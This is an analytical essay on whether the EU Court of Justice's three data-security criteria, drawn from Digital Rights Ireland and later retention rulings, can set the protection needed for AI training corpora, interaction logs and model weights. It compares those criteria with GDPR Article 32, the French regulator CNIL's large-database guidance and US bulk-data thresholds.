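# Can the EU Court's three data-security criteria set the protection required for AI training data, logs and model weights?

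## What do AI developers keep, and what does it mean to secure it?

Developers of large AI models hold three kinds of digital material that an outsider might want to steal. A training corpus is the text, images, code or other material from which a model learns. Interaction logs record what users and AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) sent to a model and what it returned, along with account and time data. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model.

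An AI company might hold a corpus of several billion web pages, a few billion stored conversations with its users, and one file of weights for its best model. Security costs money and slows down the staff who work with the material, so the company cannot give everything the highest protection and has to decide how well to guard each.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), a ruling on telephone and internet records, the Court of Justice of the EU faulted a law for lacking security rules adapted to the quantity of data held, its sensitivity and the risk of unlawful access to it. The judges were considering data held by telecom companies. A regulator might be able to use the same three criteria to set the protection for AI training data, logs and model weights, but that depends a good deal on what these things are, physically and in law.

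### The training corpus

A corpus is stored as a very large collection of compressed files. The nearest public example comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages in bulk and publishes the copies. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, which relays an investigation by The Atlantic, reports that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta are among the developers that train on its archives. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that two weeks of crawling yielded 2.14 billion pages from about 40 million hosts, or 360 tebibytes uncompressed (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes). The raw captures compress to 100,000 files totalling about 85 tebibytes, which would fit on five 20-terabyte hard drives. The plain text alone, without the pages' code and layout, compresses to under 6 tebibytes, roughly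 three kilobytes a page.

A developer would not normally train on such an archive as it stands. Engineers filter it, remove duplicates and add other material, such as licensed collections, data from commercial aggregators, or text that contractors write to order. The engineers need to read and change the corpus, and the machines need to read all of it during training. The daily need for access ends with training, but the developer still has reasons to keep the corpus. The next model will probably be trained on much of the same material, and someone may want to trace the source of a false statement or a stranger's home address in the current model's output.

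A leaked corpus may harm the people its pages describe, depending on which part gets out. Anybody can already download the August crawl, so the theft of a company's copy exposes little new about them. The theft of purchased or private material could expose much more. The company is also harmed, because a competitor could use the selected and cleaned data without doing that work itself. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, focused its study of AI security on weights partly because so much training data comes from public sources, and a developer has less exclusive control over material it has scraped or bought.

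### Interaction logs

A log is usually a database. An entry might hold an account number, a time, the user's IP address, the text the user typed, any attached file and the model's reply. If the model worked as an agent, the entry can cover many steps and include the commands it issued and the documents it opened.

Several groups have reason to look at the logs. Engineers trace faults, investigators read conversations that a filter has flagged for abuse, and researchers may want the logs as training material. Users also expect to find their past conversations when they sign in.

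EU law partly governs how long a company may keep all this, but it sets no general limit in days. Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, a company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require, with some latitude for archiving, research and statistics. It must also tell users the storage period or, if it cannot, the criteria for setting one. The permitted period therefore depends largely on which purposes the company names. A company that lists improving future models can argue for a longer period than one that lists only answering the user.

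A leak of logs harms users first, but also the people they wrote about, who may never have used the service. For example, a user may have asked the model to explain a sister's diagnosis or draft a complaint about a colleague. Even without content, records of who contacted whom, when and from where may together allow very precise conclusions about people's habits, movements and social relationships, according to the Court of Justice of the EU. Interaction logs hold similar account and time data, as well as the content of the exchange.

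### Model weights

A language model computes its answers by multiplying and adding very long lists of numbers. Training adjusts some of those numbers until the answers are good, and the weights are the final values, saved to disk. A person who opened the file would find nothing readable. In 2024, RAND put the weights of leading models at terabytes and expected them to grow, so a set of weights can take up about as much room as the compressed text of two billion web pages. Engineers often split the weights into pieces instead of keeping them in one file, and load copies onto many servers, but a thief needs only one complete copy.

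Training accounts for almost all the expense. RAND cited training cost estimates of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. At those prices, now more than two years old, somebody with a stolen copy could generate over 15 trillion tokens before spending what GPT-4 cost to train. The thief would also need computing power and the model's architecture, its structure before training, which RAND thought an attacker might infer from the weights.

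Few people need to read the weights themselves. RAND observed that most uses do not require flexible access to the full set, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that accepts questions and returns answers but makes copying the weights difficult. But customers expect the model to be online at all hours, so the developer cannot disconnect the weights from every network, as it could an archived corpus, while it sells access to the model. It may archive them afterwards.

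Weights are easier to contain than the know-how behind them. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a company can isolate weights as discrete digital artefacts on secured servers, while techniques and design ideas exist in code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. However, someone who obtains the weights can learn some of the techniques from them.

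When a model's weights leak, the company loses exclusive use of the model it invested in, but outsiders may suffer greater losses. If a criminal uses a stolen model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients are harmed, even though the weights contained no information about them. Once a developer has published a model's weights for anyone to download, it no longer has a reason to guard its own copy against theft.

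### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists divide protection into three aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Guichet.lu's *Personal data breach*, a glossary entry from the Luxembourg government's information portal, sorts breaches in the same way. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the material. It fails when an intruder copies a company's conversation logs or an employee browses them without authorisation. Integrity means that nobody alters the material by accident or without authority. An attacker can violate it without taking anything, for example by slipping doctored documents into a training corpus so that the finished model writes insecure code. Availability means that authorised people can reach the material when they need it. It fails when an attacker deletes or encrypts the only copies of a model's weights.

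These aims can conflict. Backups protect availability, but each one is another copy that someone could steal. Some failures are also easier to repair than others. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, and if it notices the doctored documents, it can remove them and retrain the model, though retraining costs money. But it has no reliable way to recover a stolen copy, and it may not notice the theft for some time because the original is still in place.

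### Four legal terms

Under the GDPR, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable human being. Someone can be identified indirectly, through a number, a location or an online identifier. A log entry with an account number but no name is therefore personal data when held by a company that can match the number to a customer. The EU is now revising the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, but this definition may well survive. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported in October 2026 that the member states had agreed to keep it but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

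The controller is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A developer that runs its own chatbot is the controller of the resulting logs. If a hospital builds the developer's model into a service for patients, the hospital may be the controller and the developer its processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf.

A personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or lets somebody see it without authority. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on EU data protection law, lists the possible damage in *Personal data breaches*: identity theft, fraud, discrimination, financial loss, and the loss of control over one's own data. Controllers must report certain breaches to a data protection authority within 72 hours. Under this definition, a thief who copies model weights that contain no personal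 data has not caused a personal data breach, however much damage the thief goes on to do. It is harder to determine whether a given set of weights contains personal data, because of memorisation, the storage in a model's weights of training passages that can later be reproduced.

Retention means keeping data after they have served their original purpose. A telephone company needs a record of a call to bill the customer, and any call data it still holds after billing are retained data. A conversation log becomes retained data in much the same way once the user has the answer and no longer needs the history. The term fits model weights badly, because they still serve their original purpose while the model is in use.

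### The three criteria and the difficulty with weights

The Court of Justice of the EU interprets EU law, checks whether EU legislation is lawful, and answers national courts' questions on both. One standard for that check is the EU Charter, which sets out fundamental rights, including privacy and data protection. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU body that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, notes in *Charter of Fundamental Rights* that the Charter has been legally binding since 2009.

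*New Data Security Requirements and the Proceduralization of Mass Surveillance Law* (Zuiderveen Borgesius and Arnbak, 2015) describes the 2014 judgment as a completely new framework for regulating data security in the EU. The criteria concern how much data somebody holds, how damaging or revealing the data are, and how likely someone with no right to the data is to get them. Common sense would suggest much the same factors for protecting paper files.

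The judges wrote the criteria for records about people, and when such records are stolen, a larger quantity usually means more people harmed. If a thief takes two million customer files instead of one million, about twice as many people are at risk, provided that the files are similar and belong to different customers. This is only a rough guide, because some files can do a person far more harm than others.

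Of the Court's three criteria, only the risk of unlawful access carries over fairly well to model weights, because an attacker can break into a server whatever it stores. Sensitivity needs a new meaning, since a conversation about an illness is sensitive because of what it discloses about the patient, while weights are sensitive chiefly because of what somebody could do with the model. Quantity is hard to apply because a set of weights is one object. A regulator could count its files, but that number depends on how the engineers chose to split it. The regulator could instead count bytes, but the total would be close to that of a text archive anyone may download. Neither figure shows how many people a thief could harm. Partial theft also has different effects, since half of a log exposes about half of the conversations, while half of a weights file may not run at all.

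The company with billions of web pages, billions of conversations and one file of weights would therefore make a serious mistake if it divided its security budget by the number of items in each store. It would spend most of the money on the web pages and logs, including pages that Common Crawl gives away, and almost none on the weights.

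## What did the Court require, and is it really a test?

### The Data Retention Directive

EU privacy law requires telephone companies to erase their call records or make them anonymous once they no longer need them for billing, though member states may make exceptions for purposes such as fighting crime. After the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, the EU adopted Directive 2006/24, the Data Retention Directive, which required every member state to make its telephone and internet companies keep such records for six months to two years.

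The records showed who had contacted whom, when, for how long, with what equipment and, for mobile phones, from which network cell. They included unanswered calls. EU judges call this traffic and location data, more commonly known as metadata. The directive did not cover the content of calls and messages.

One short article, Article 7, covered security. It required companies to protect the retained data as well as they protected the data on their networks, and to take "appropriate" measures against loss, alteration and unauthorised access. Only specially authorised staff could see the data. Companies had to destroy the data when the retention period ended, except for anything the authorities had already obtained and preserved. Two older directives set the general EU rules on what counted as appropriate, and both let companies take cost into account.

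Digital Rights Ireland, a campaign group, challenged the directive in the Irish High Court in August 2006. In Austria, the government of the province of Carinthia and more than 11,000 other applicants brought similar challenges. Judges in both countries asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) whether the directive was compatible with the Charter. The CJEU declared the whole directive invalid in April 2014.

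### What the Court objected to

The judges began with how much the records, taken together, reveal about a person (paragraph 27). They held that storing the records interfered with privacy even if the police never asked for them. A law that requires such storage must therefore contain clear and precise rules and minimum safeguards against abuse and unlawful access (paragraph 54). The judgment comes closest to a scale in paragraph 55, where the judges wrote that the need for safeguards is "all the greater" when computers process the data automatically and there is a significant risk of unlawful access.

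Most of the faults the Court then listed had little to do with security. The directive covered practically the entire European population, including people with no link to crime and people whose communications are subject to professional secrecy. It set no proper limits on police access and did not require prior review by a court or an independent body. It also set the same minimum storage period for every kind of data, however useful to an investigation. The Court discussed security last, in paragraphs 66 to 68, after finding that the directive did not confine the interference to what was strictly necessary. It therefore never had to say whether weak security alone would have invalidated the directive.

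The three criteria come from paragraph 66, where the Court faulted Article 7 for lacking rules "specific and adapted to" them. Such rules would have to govern security clearly and strictly to ensure the data's "full integrity and confidentiality". As Zuiderveen Borgesius and Arnbak point out, these terms appear in the usual definition of information security, although the Court left out availability. The omission is understandable, since customers lose little if their call records disappear from an archive kept for the police. No engineer can deliver "full" integrity and confidentiality in the literal sense, and the Court did not explain how close a company must come.

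In paragraph 67, the Court found that the directive did not ensure a particularly high level of protection because it allowed companies to consider what security would cost them. Zuiderveen Borgesius and Arnbak connect this with security economics, a field whose scholars argue that systems often fail because the organisations defending them do not suffer all the harm a failure causes. A telephone company that loses a million call records may have to pay for an investigation and some compensation, but its customers must live with strangers knowing where they have been. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore probably spend too little on security.

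The two scholars go further and read the paragraph as an implicit condemnation of the EU's entire approach to data security, because the EU's general laws also let companies consider cost. That reading is probably too broad. The Court was considering data that the state had forced companies to keep about nearly everyone, and the GDPR, adopted two years later, still mentions cost in Article 32, its security rule.

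In the same paragraph, the Court also wanted the law to ensure that data was irreversibly destroyed at the end of the period, whereas Article 7 had only required companies to destroy it. A company that deletes records from its main database but leaves them on a backup tape would presumably not meet that standard.

Finally, in paragraph 68, the Court objected that companies could store the data outside the EU. The Charter requires an independent authority to check compliance with data protection rules. The directive did provide for supervisory authorities, but the Court did not consider their control fully ensured if the data could be stored elsewhere.

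### From a fault in a law to a duty on companies

The ruling did not automatically cancel the national laws that carried out the directive. The ePrivacy Directive, the EU's privacy law for electronic communications, also still allowed member states to require some retention. Challenges to Swedish and British laws led to the CJEU's December 2016 judgment in *Tele2 Sverige and Watson and Others*.

Paragraph 122 of that judgment applies the three criteria to telephone and internet companies, whereas in 2014 the Court had used them to describe rules that a directive lacked. The Court held that, given these criteria, the companies themselves must guarantee a particularly high level of protection and security. National law must also require the data to be stored within the EU and irreversibly destroyed at the end of the retention period. Under paragraph 123, member states must ensure that an independent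 authority reviews compliance.

The legal basis for the new duty is a little awkward. The CJEU took it from Article 4 of the ePrivacy Directive, which requires "appropriate" measures and lets companies consider cost. In 2014 the Court had cited part of that article when explaining why EU law did not ensure a particularly high level of security, and the article had not changed since. The Court seems to have decided that, for data of this kind, only a particularly high level counts as appropriate. It did not repeat its earlier remark about cost, though it cited the paragraph containing it.

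The criteria are also missing from the operative part of *Tele2*, which formally answers the questions asked and is the part of the judgment that matters most to national courts. It rules out national laws that let the authorities use retained data for crimes that aren't serious, let them use it without prior review, or don't require the data to stay in the EU. It doesn't mention a particularly high level of security either. The Court left the Swedish and British judges to decide whether the security their laws required was good enough, and gave them no scale for measuring it.

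Neither judgment binds an AI developer directly. The Charter binds the EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. The duty in *Tele2* falls on providers of electronic communications services. Those providers also had to keep the data, whereas an AI developer usually chooses to keep its logs. Anyone who applies the three criteria to AI therefore does so by analogy, unless a legislature has written them into a statute.

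### Do the criteria amount to a test?

In 2015, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Arnbak described quantity, sensitivity and risk as "three new criteria" for assessing how much data security human rights law requires. Only quantity was really new, because the EU's 1995 data protection directive already tied security to the risks of the processing and the nature of the data, which come close to the risk and sensitivity criteria.

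The more important novelty was that the Court drew these demands from the Charter and directed them at legislators. Even this had a partial precedent in *I. v. Finland* (2008), where the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg, held that a country can breach the European Convention on Human Rights by failing to secure medical data adequately.

A regulator could use the criteria as a test only if the facts about a database determined the level of protection it required. Suppose a clinic holds the HIV results of 3,000 patients on a well-guarded server, and a retailer holds the delivery addresses of 30 million customers on a badly guarded one. The clinic's data are more sensitive, but the retailer has more data and its server is easier to break into. The Court did not say how to weigh the criteria against each other, so they don't settle which of the two needs stricter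 rules. It did not need to in 2014, because the call records of nearly everyone in Europe were at once numerous, revealing and attractive to intruders.

The Court gave no units for quantity either. It could mean the number of people, the number of records, or the number of months the records go back. These measures give different results in practice, and the last overlaps with the second criterion, sensitivity. A single call record usually reveals little, but two years of one person's calls may show where they sleep, whom they love and which doctor they see. In *Tele2*, the CJEU held that a profile built from metadata is no less sensitive than the content of communications (paragraph 99). Such data are therefore sensitive partly because there are so many of them about each person. A regulator who scored quantity and sensitivity separately and added the scores would count some of the same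 harm twice.

The result is just as hard to grade. In both judgments the Court reached a single level, "particularly high", and did not describe a merely high or ordinary one. Paragraph 40 of the 2014 judgment could be read as setting a lower threshold. There the Court held that the directive did not damage the essence of the right to data protection, because Article 7 contained some security principles, although in paragraph 66 it found the same article too weak. So a law with no security rules might violate the essence of the right, while a law with a few general principles avoids that but may still be disproportionate. These two thresholds are far apart, and neither is specific enough to settle whether a measure such as disk encryption is required.

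The criteria work better as a test of legislation. A judge can check whether a statute contains security rules specific to the amount of data, their sensitivity and the danger of intrusion. The Data Retention Directive plainly contained no such rules. Zuiderveen Borgesius and Arnbak used the criteria in roughly this way to assess an EU proposal to retain airline passenger records. They observed that all three factors were present and that the EU institutions had not specifically considered the new requirements, and they predicted that the proposal would come before the Court. They did not try to calculate how much security the passenger records needed, and the judgment would not have helped them do so.

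### Too much procedure, or too much abstraction?

The same two scholars, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Arnbak, welcomed the result of the 2014 judgment but had a deeper worry about it. Nearly all the faults the Court listed were procedural. A government could follow the list by adding detailed access rules, setting separate storage periods for different kinds of data, tightening security and keeping the servers in Europe, and then record everyone's calls as before. They call this danger proceduralisation. In their view, mass surveillance is unacceptable even with good safeguards, and the Court should have said so clearly. The Court did mention that the directive affected practically everybody in Europe, but only as one argument among several, so it was unclear whether that fact alone would have been enough to invalidate the directive.

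For some years the Court seemed to hold that a retention law had to keep data secure, but that no amount of security could make up for collecting data about everybody. In *Tele2* it ruled out general and indiscriminate retention of everyone's traffic and location data for fighting crime, and allowed only targeted retention, limited for example to areas with a high risk of serious crime. In *SpaceNet* (2022) it ruled against a German law that kept some data for ten weeks and other data for four, even though the law had rules meant to protect the data against abuse and unlawful access.

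Charleton and O'Connor make the opposite complaint about these cases in *EU Data Nullification*. They argue that the Court has protected "excessively abstract rights" at the expense of concrete ones, such as those of murder victims. Charleton is a judge of the Supreme Court of Ireland, writing in a personal capacity, and O'Connor was a researcher there. They say that the Court first went wrong in *Digital Rights Ireland*, that the later judgments followed from that mistake, and that none of those judgments contains a convincing principle of balance.

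Charleton and O'Connor's best evidence comes from old criminal trials. After the 1998 bombing of Omagh in Northern Ireland, which killed dozens of people, investigators found two mobile phones that had exchanged short calls while moving along the same route to the town and back. The pattern suggested that a scout car had driven about 1.5 kilometres ahead of the car with the bomb. One phone belonged to a man who had lent it without knowing why the borrower wanted it. Police could not have picked out that phone in advance, and Charleton and O'Connor doubt that any map of high-crime areas would have covered the route. They conclude that targeted retention requires the police to predict crimes.

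That is a serious objection to targeted retention, though it bears less on security. The paper also describes stored billing data as inert, because nobody can understand them without specialist processing. This argument is weaker, because if the police can make the data intelligible, a thief with similar skills can too, without a judge's approval. The two papers argue for opposite results, but neither finds in the Court's judgments a rule for how much intrusion is too much.

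### Watertight separation

In October 2020 the Court ruled in a case brought by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, and others. The ruling graded the reasons a state needs for keeping data, but it did not set matching levels of security for the data. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, summarise the outcome as a hierarchy of purposes. A genuine threat to national security could justify keeping everyone's metadata for a time. Serious crime could justify keeping everyone's source IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. Any crime could justify keeping civil identity data such as names and addresses. The more serious the interference, the stronger the state's reason had to be, and seriousness depended on how sensitive the data were and whether someone could build a precise profile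 from them.

The Court took data security into account in a second case from the same group, *La Quadrature du Net II*. The case concerned HADOPI, the French agency that combats online copyright infringement. Rights holders collected the IP addresses of people sharing films or music without permission, and HADOPI then asked internet providers who had been using those addresses. It made several million automated requests a year. A user received two warnings, and after a third infringement the agency could refer the case to a prosecutor. This looked unlawful under the 2020 ruling, because sharing a film is not a serious crime and the Court had treated general retention of IP addresses as a serious interference that only fighting serious crime could justify.

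In *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), the CJEU allowed the system on conditions. It reasoned that IP addresses threaten privacy mainly when someone can combine them with other data to track a person's activity online. If the law requires providers to store the data so that nobody can draw precise conclusions about a person's private life from it, the interference is no longer serious, and fighting ordinary offences can justify it. The Court suggested doing this through a "genuinely watertight separation" between categories of data.

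A provider might keep its customers' names in one store, the history of who used which IP address in another, and location records in a third. No employee could search across all three. One controlled process would accept an IP address and a time, and return the matching name. According to Charleton and O'Connor, the Court also required a secure and reliable computer system, a linking process that does not undermine the separation, and regular review by a public authority other than the one that wants the data. HADOPI's officials may use an IP address only to identify its holder and may not track what else that person does online. In cases of repeated infringement, a court or independent body must review the request before officials link a name to the titles of the works, and the review cannot be fully automated.

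The 2024 ruling complicates the three criteria. In 2014 the Court treated sensitivity as a reason to demand more security, but in 2024 it treated a particular kind of security as a reason to consider the same data less sensitive. Each idea makes sense on its own, since a list of IP addresses that nobody can connect to names is less revealing. But a regulator who combined them carelessly could reason in a circle: the data are sensitive, so the company separates them, so they are no longer sensitive, so the company may relax its security. The regulator can avoid this by judging sensitivity as if the separation had failed, at least when deciding how strong the separation must be. The Court's demand for regular independent review supports this approach.

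In *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, says it thinks internet providers are unlikely to store data separately in this way at present. It also fears that governments will use the permission and ignore the condition. EDRi offers no survey of providers, but its fear is reasonable, because many states already allowed access to IP addresses for all offences when the Court's earlier rulings forbade it. EDRi also points out that police now have an incentive to describe a request as harmless, because they can then avoid asking a court.

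EDRi also objects that the police usually know already that someone at an IP address visited a certain website or wrote a certain message, and want to find out who it was. Once they receive a name, they can attach it to that behaviour, however well the provider has separated its files. The Court thought that sensitive revelations would be atypical in HADOPI's case, where officials see little more than the name of a film or a song. EDRi doubts that this holds for most other investigations, and its doubt seems justified. Separation is also harder to achieve when a person types a name and an illness into the same chat message.

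The applicants, including La Quadrature du Net, were blunter. La Quadrature's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) calls the decision a major U-turn that permits mass, automated access to IP addresses. The applicants had lost, so they had reason to put it strongly, but Charleton and O'Connor, who oppose them in the wider argument, also found the ruling inconsistent. They ask why the Court was so concerned about impunity for copyright infringement when it had refused to relax its rules for murder.

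### The Belgian case and the Advocate General's proposal

*Académie Fiscale*, a dispute about a 2022 Belgian law, raises the question of whether separation can justify keeping all traffic and location data, not only IP addresses. The CJEU's *Hearing* notice lists professional organisations, rights associations and individuals among those who say the law makes companies retain too much data. The stated purposes of the disputed rules are to combat fraud and malicious use of networks and to protect network security.

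An Advocate General, an independent legal adviser at the Court, may propose a solution before the judges decide such a case. Maciej Szpunar did so on 3 September 2026. According to the CJEU's press release *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026), he would extend the reasoning of the 2024 judgment to every scheme for retaining traffic and location data. A state could order companies to keep everyone's data for any purpose the ePrivacy Directive recognises, including fighting crime. The companies would have to keep the categories of data genuinely separate for the whole retention period, so that nobody could combine them into a picture of someone's private life. The retention could not go beyond what was strictly necessary.

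Part of the argument is about security. Berthélémy and Lund report Szpunar's observation that the case law since 2020 forces companies to keep several overlapping sets of retained data, one for national security, one for serious crime and one for lesser offences. Each additional set gives thieves more to steal and employees more to misuse. A single store with strict internal partitions might well be safer than three ordinary ones, but it would hold data about everyone, while targeted retention is meant to leave most people out. The proposal therefore accepts more data in return for what may be a lower risk of unlawful access. Whether that is justified depends on how much weight each criterion deserves, which the Court has never said.

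Berthélémy and Lund, who also wrote EDRi's analysis of the HADOPI case, reject the bargain. They accept that the present rules are complicated but blame the exceptions the Court has made since 2020, and they would simplify the law by returning to the stricter standard. They also recall that the Court has always treated storing data as an interference separate from accessing them. If that principle still holds, keeping databases separate can reduce what people learn from the data, but a company is still recording everyone's movements on the state's orders. They add that Szpunar persuaded the Court to change course in the HADOPI case.

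Even under this more permissive approach, the Belgian law would fail. It authorises companies to keep a very broad set of data without making them separate the categories. In certain circumstances it also lets them decide which data they need to keep and extend the retention period. Szpunar considers such a law too unclear and imprecise to give people the safeguards that EU law requires. The Court made a similar complaint in 2014 about letting companies weigh the cost of security. Both times, the legislature had left an important decision to the business holding the data. A rule requiring AI developers to adopt whatever security they considered suitable for their logs would invite the same criticism.

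The opinion does not bind the judges, who began their deliberations in September and had not ruled by early December 2026. If they follow Szpunar, how a telephone company arranges its databases will help determine whether a state may order it to record everybody. Otherwise, watertight separation may remain a special rule for identifying people from their IP addresses.

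## How have lawmakers and regulators turned such factors into graded duties?

### Article 32 of the GDPR

When a company keeps personal data by choice, the main EU security rule it must follow is Article 32 of the GDPR. The article requires controllers and processors to take technical and organisational measures that provide "a level of security appropriate to the risk". In choosing them, a company must consider the state of the art, the cost of the measures, the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and how likely and how severe any harm to people would be. The article lists encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing, but requires each only where appropriate.

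The Court's three criteria can all be considered under Article 32. Sensitivity affects how severe the harm would be, and the article's second paragraph lists unauthorised access among the risks to assess. Quantity is less explicit, but "scope" presumably includes the number of people concerned, and one of the GDPR's recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles) lists large amounts of data and large numbers of people among the sources of risk.

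Article 32 differs from the Court's 2014 ruling mainly on cost. It requires every company to consider the expense of security, whereas the Court objected to a law that let telephone companies do so. In 2023 the Court clarified how much discretion Article 32 gives companies, in a case about a breach at the Bulgarian tax agency.

### The Bulgarian tax agency

In July 2019, Bulgarian media revealed that someone had broken into the National Revenue Agency's computers and that personal data from them had appeared online. The breach affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One, whom the court papers call VB, asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone might misuse her data, or blackmail, assault or even kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because outsiders had carried out the attack and partly because she had not proved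 that the agency had neglected its security. She would probably have needed access to the agency's systems to prove that. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the CJEU what Article 32 requires.

The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) that a breach does not by itself prove that the security measures were inappropriate (paragraph 39). The GDPR sets up a system for managing risk and does not claim to eliminate it. It also requires controllers to be able to demonstrate that their measures were appropriate, which would be pointless if every breach proved otherwise. But the controller bears the burden of proof (paragraph 52), so the agency had to show that its security was appropriate. It could not escape liability merely because criminals had attacked it, and would have to prove that no failing of its own had caused the damage.

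Under paragraph 42, a court makes the assessment in two stages. It first identifies the risks of a breach, their likelihood and severity, and the possible consequences for people. It then checks whether the measures suit those risks, taking into account the state of the art, the cost of the measures, and the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing.

Cost matters only at the second stage. A company can therefore argue that a measure is too expensive for the protection it adds, but not that the risk is small because its budget is small. If a chatbot company stored its users' conversations unencrypted, the court would first consider what a thief could learn from them and how easily a thief could get in. It would then ask whether encryption was a reasonable precaution. Since encryption is cheap and common, the company would struggle to defend not using it. It might more easily defend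 a decision not to build a separate data centre for the logs.

The controller has some discretion in choosing its measures, but national courts must review the substance of the choice (paragraphs 45 to 47). They must examine the measures, how the controller applied them and what effect they had in practice, so a well-written security policy that nobody followed would not be enough. A court does not always have to order an expert's report, and it may not simply adopt a report's conclusion.

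A judge can overrule the business holding the data, which partly answers the objection that such a rule leaves an important decision to that business. But the judge will often review the measures only after a breach, and the CJEU gave national judges no scale for deciding how much protection to require. It mentioned the six million people only when describing the facts, and never said whether an agency with six million files must do more than one with six thousand. In paragraph 30, it also said that the measures must be intended to avoid any breach "in so far as it is at all possible", which is hard to reconcile with a rule that lets companies consider cost.

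### Which standard would bind an AI developer?

Article 32 normally sets the standard for any personal data in an AI developer's logs and training text. It binds a developer that is established in the EU or offers its service to people there. The stricter duty in *Tele2* covers only telephone and internet providers.

That could change if a legislature ordered AI companies to keep everyone's conversations for the police, because the legislature would have to meet the Charter standard of 2014. A log might therefore need stronger protection if the state, rather than the company, had decided to keep it, even though a thief would learn the same things from it. The difference is partly justified because people can't avoid a law the way they can avoid a service that keeps too much. This justification hardly applies to people whom others discuss with a chatbot, since they didn't choose to use the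 service.

Article 32 does not cover weights that contain no personal data, however dangerous the model is. Only other laws, including newer ones written for AI, can require a company to secure them.

### A line at two million people

A regulator can make Article 32 more predictable by stating what it expects for a particular kind of database. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, did so for large databases in spring 2025, after a run of big breaches. According to King & Spalding's *New security measures for large databases*, the guidance covers systems that handle personal data on several million people, including all their components, networks and applications. The CNIL expects multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone, for all access from outside. Data Protection Report's *Cybersecurity and personal data* (2026) adds that the guidance calls for real-time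 analysis of network traffic, regular staff training and closer supervision of processors.

The CNIL had good evidence for concentrating on logins. Baker McKenzie's *France*, a note on the guidance, reports that 80 percent of the major breaches identified in 2024 involved an employee's or contractor's account protected only by a password.

The guidance's scope is less clear. Youzer's *Mandatory 2FA*, a software vendor's newsletter, says it covers databases with data on more than two million people. The lawyers at King & Spalding and Data Protection Report write only of "several million", so a company should be cautious about relying on the lower figure. A company with 2.3 million customers is plainly covered if the threshold is two million, but can't be sure if it is "several million".

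A company below the threshold could still violate Article 32, because the guidance interprets that article and doesn't replace it. In October 2024, months before the guidance appeared, an attacker broke into the systems of two French telecom companies, Free Mobile and Free, and gained access to more than 24 million subscriber contracts, some with bank account numbers. According to Mondaq's *CNIL sanctions Free Mobile and Free for various breaches of the GDPR*, the CNIL found that the companies had violated Article 32, partly because of weak login procedures for remote access to their private network. In January 2026 it fined them €42 million in total, without needing a numerical threshold.

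The threshold serves mainly as notice to companies. A company above it will find it very hard to persuade the CNIL that passwords alone were appropriate, but a company below it must still justify its choice if challenged. Companies have reason to heed the notice because the CNIL planned to devote half of its 2026 controls and enforcement actions to cybersecurity, according to its *Annual report* for 2025.

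The threshold's weakness is that it depends only on the number of people, regardless of what the files contain. The retailer with 30 million delivery addresses is far above it, while the clinic with 3,000 HIV results is far below. This guidance therefore gives the clinic no specific instruction about logins, even though a leak could do each of its patients much more harm than it would do each of the retailer's customers.

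### Thresholds that fall as sensitivity rises

The US Justice Department combined quantity and sensitivity in *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), a rule published in the Federal Register and now in Part 202 of Title 28 of the federal regulations. It is meant to stop China, Russia and a few other states from obtaining Americans' data. For most kinds of data, it applies only to "bulk" quantities, and the more sensitive the data, the smaller the quantity that counts as bulk. Constangy's *What the Sensitive Data Rule means for “bulk data”* lists the thresholds:

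| Kind of data | The rule applies above |
| --- | --- |
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other biological data of a similar kind, such as data on a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as facial images and retina scans | 1,000 people |
| Precise location data | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Identifiers, such as names with social security numbers | 100,000 people |

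Above the threshold, an American company may not sell the data to the listed countries or to people and businesses linked to them. It may make some other deals that give them access, such as hiring a supplier or an employee, but only if it meets security requirements set by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

In the table, one person's genome counts as much as ten people's fingerprints, a hundred people's health records or a thousand people's identifiers. The CJEU has never provided anything like this. The weights are open to dispute, and they may not match the harm to the people concerned, since the Justice Department was thinking of foreign intelligence services. A stolen HIV result could easily hurt a patient more than a stolen genome. Privacy World's *Transferring U.S. Data Overseas* (2025) also points out that 1,000 people is a low number for something called "bulk". But critics can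 see the numbers they are disputing, and the department can revise them.

The definition, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 202.205*, requires a company to add up everything it has transferred to the same foreign party over the preceding 12 months. The company therefore can't stay under the limit by splitting a transfer, for example by sending 600 people's fingerprints in March and another 600 in June. It doesn't have to add together transfers to different parties, so five unconnected buyers could each receive 900 people's fingerprints, or 4,500 in all, without reaching the threshold. However, another part of the rule prohibits deliberate evasion.

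For a mixed dataset, the lowest threshold among its categories applies. A file with the health records and fingerprints of 5,000 people is therefore covered, although the health records alone would not be. The rule still applies if the data are encrypted or the names are removed. Some government-related data, including certain precise location data, are covered in any quantity, evidently because the department thought that a single record could do serious damage.

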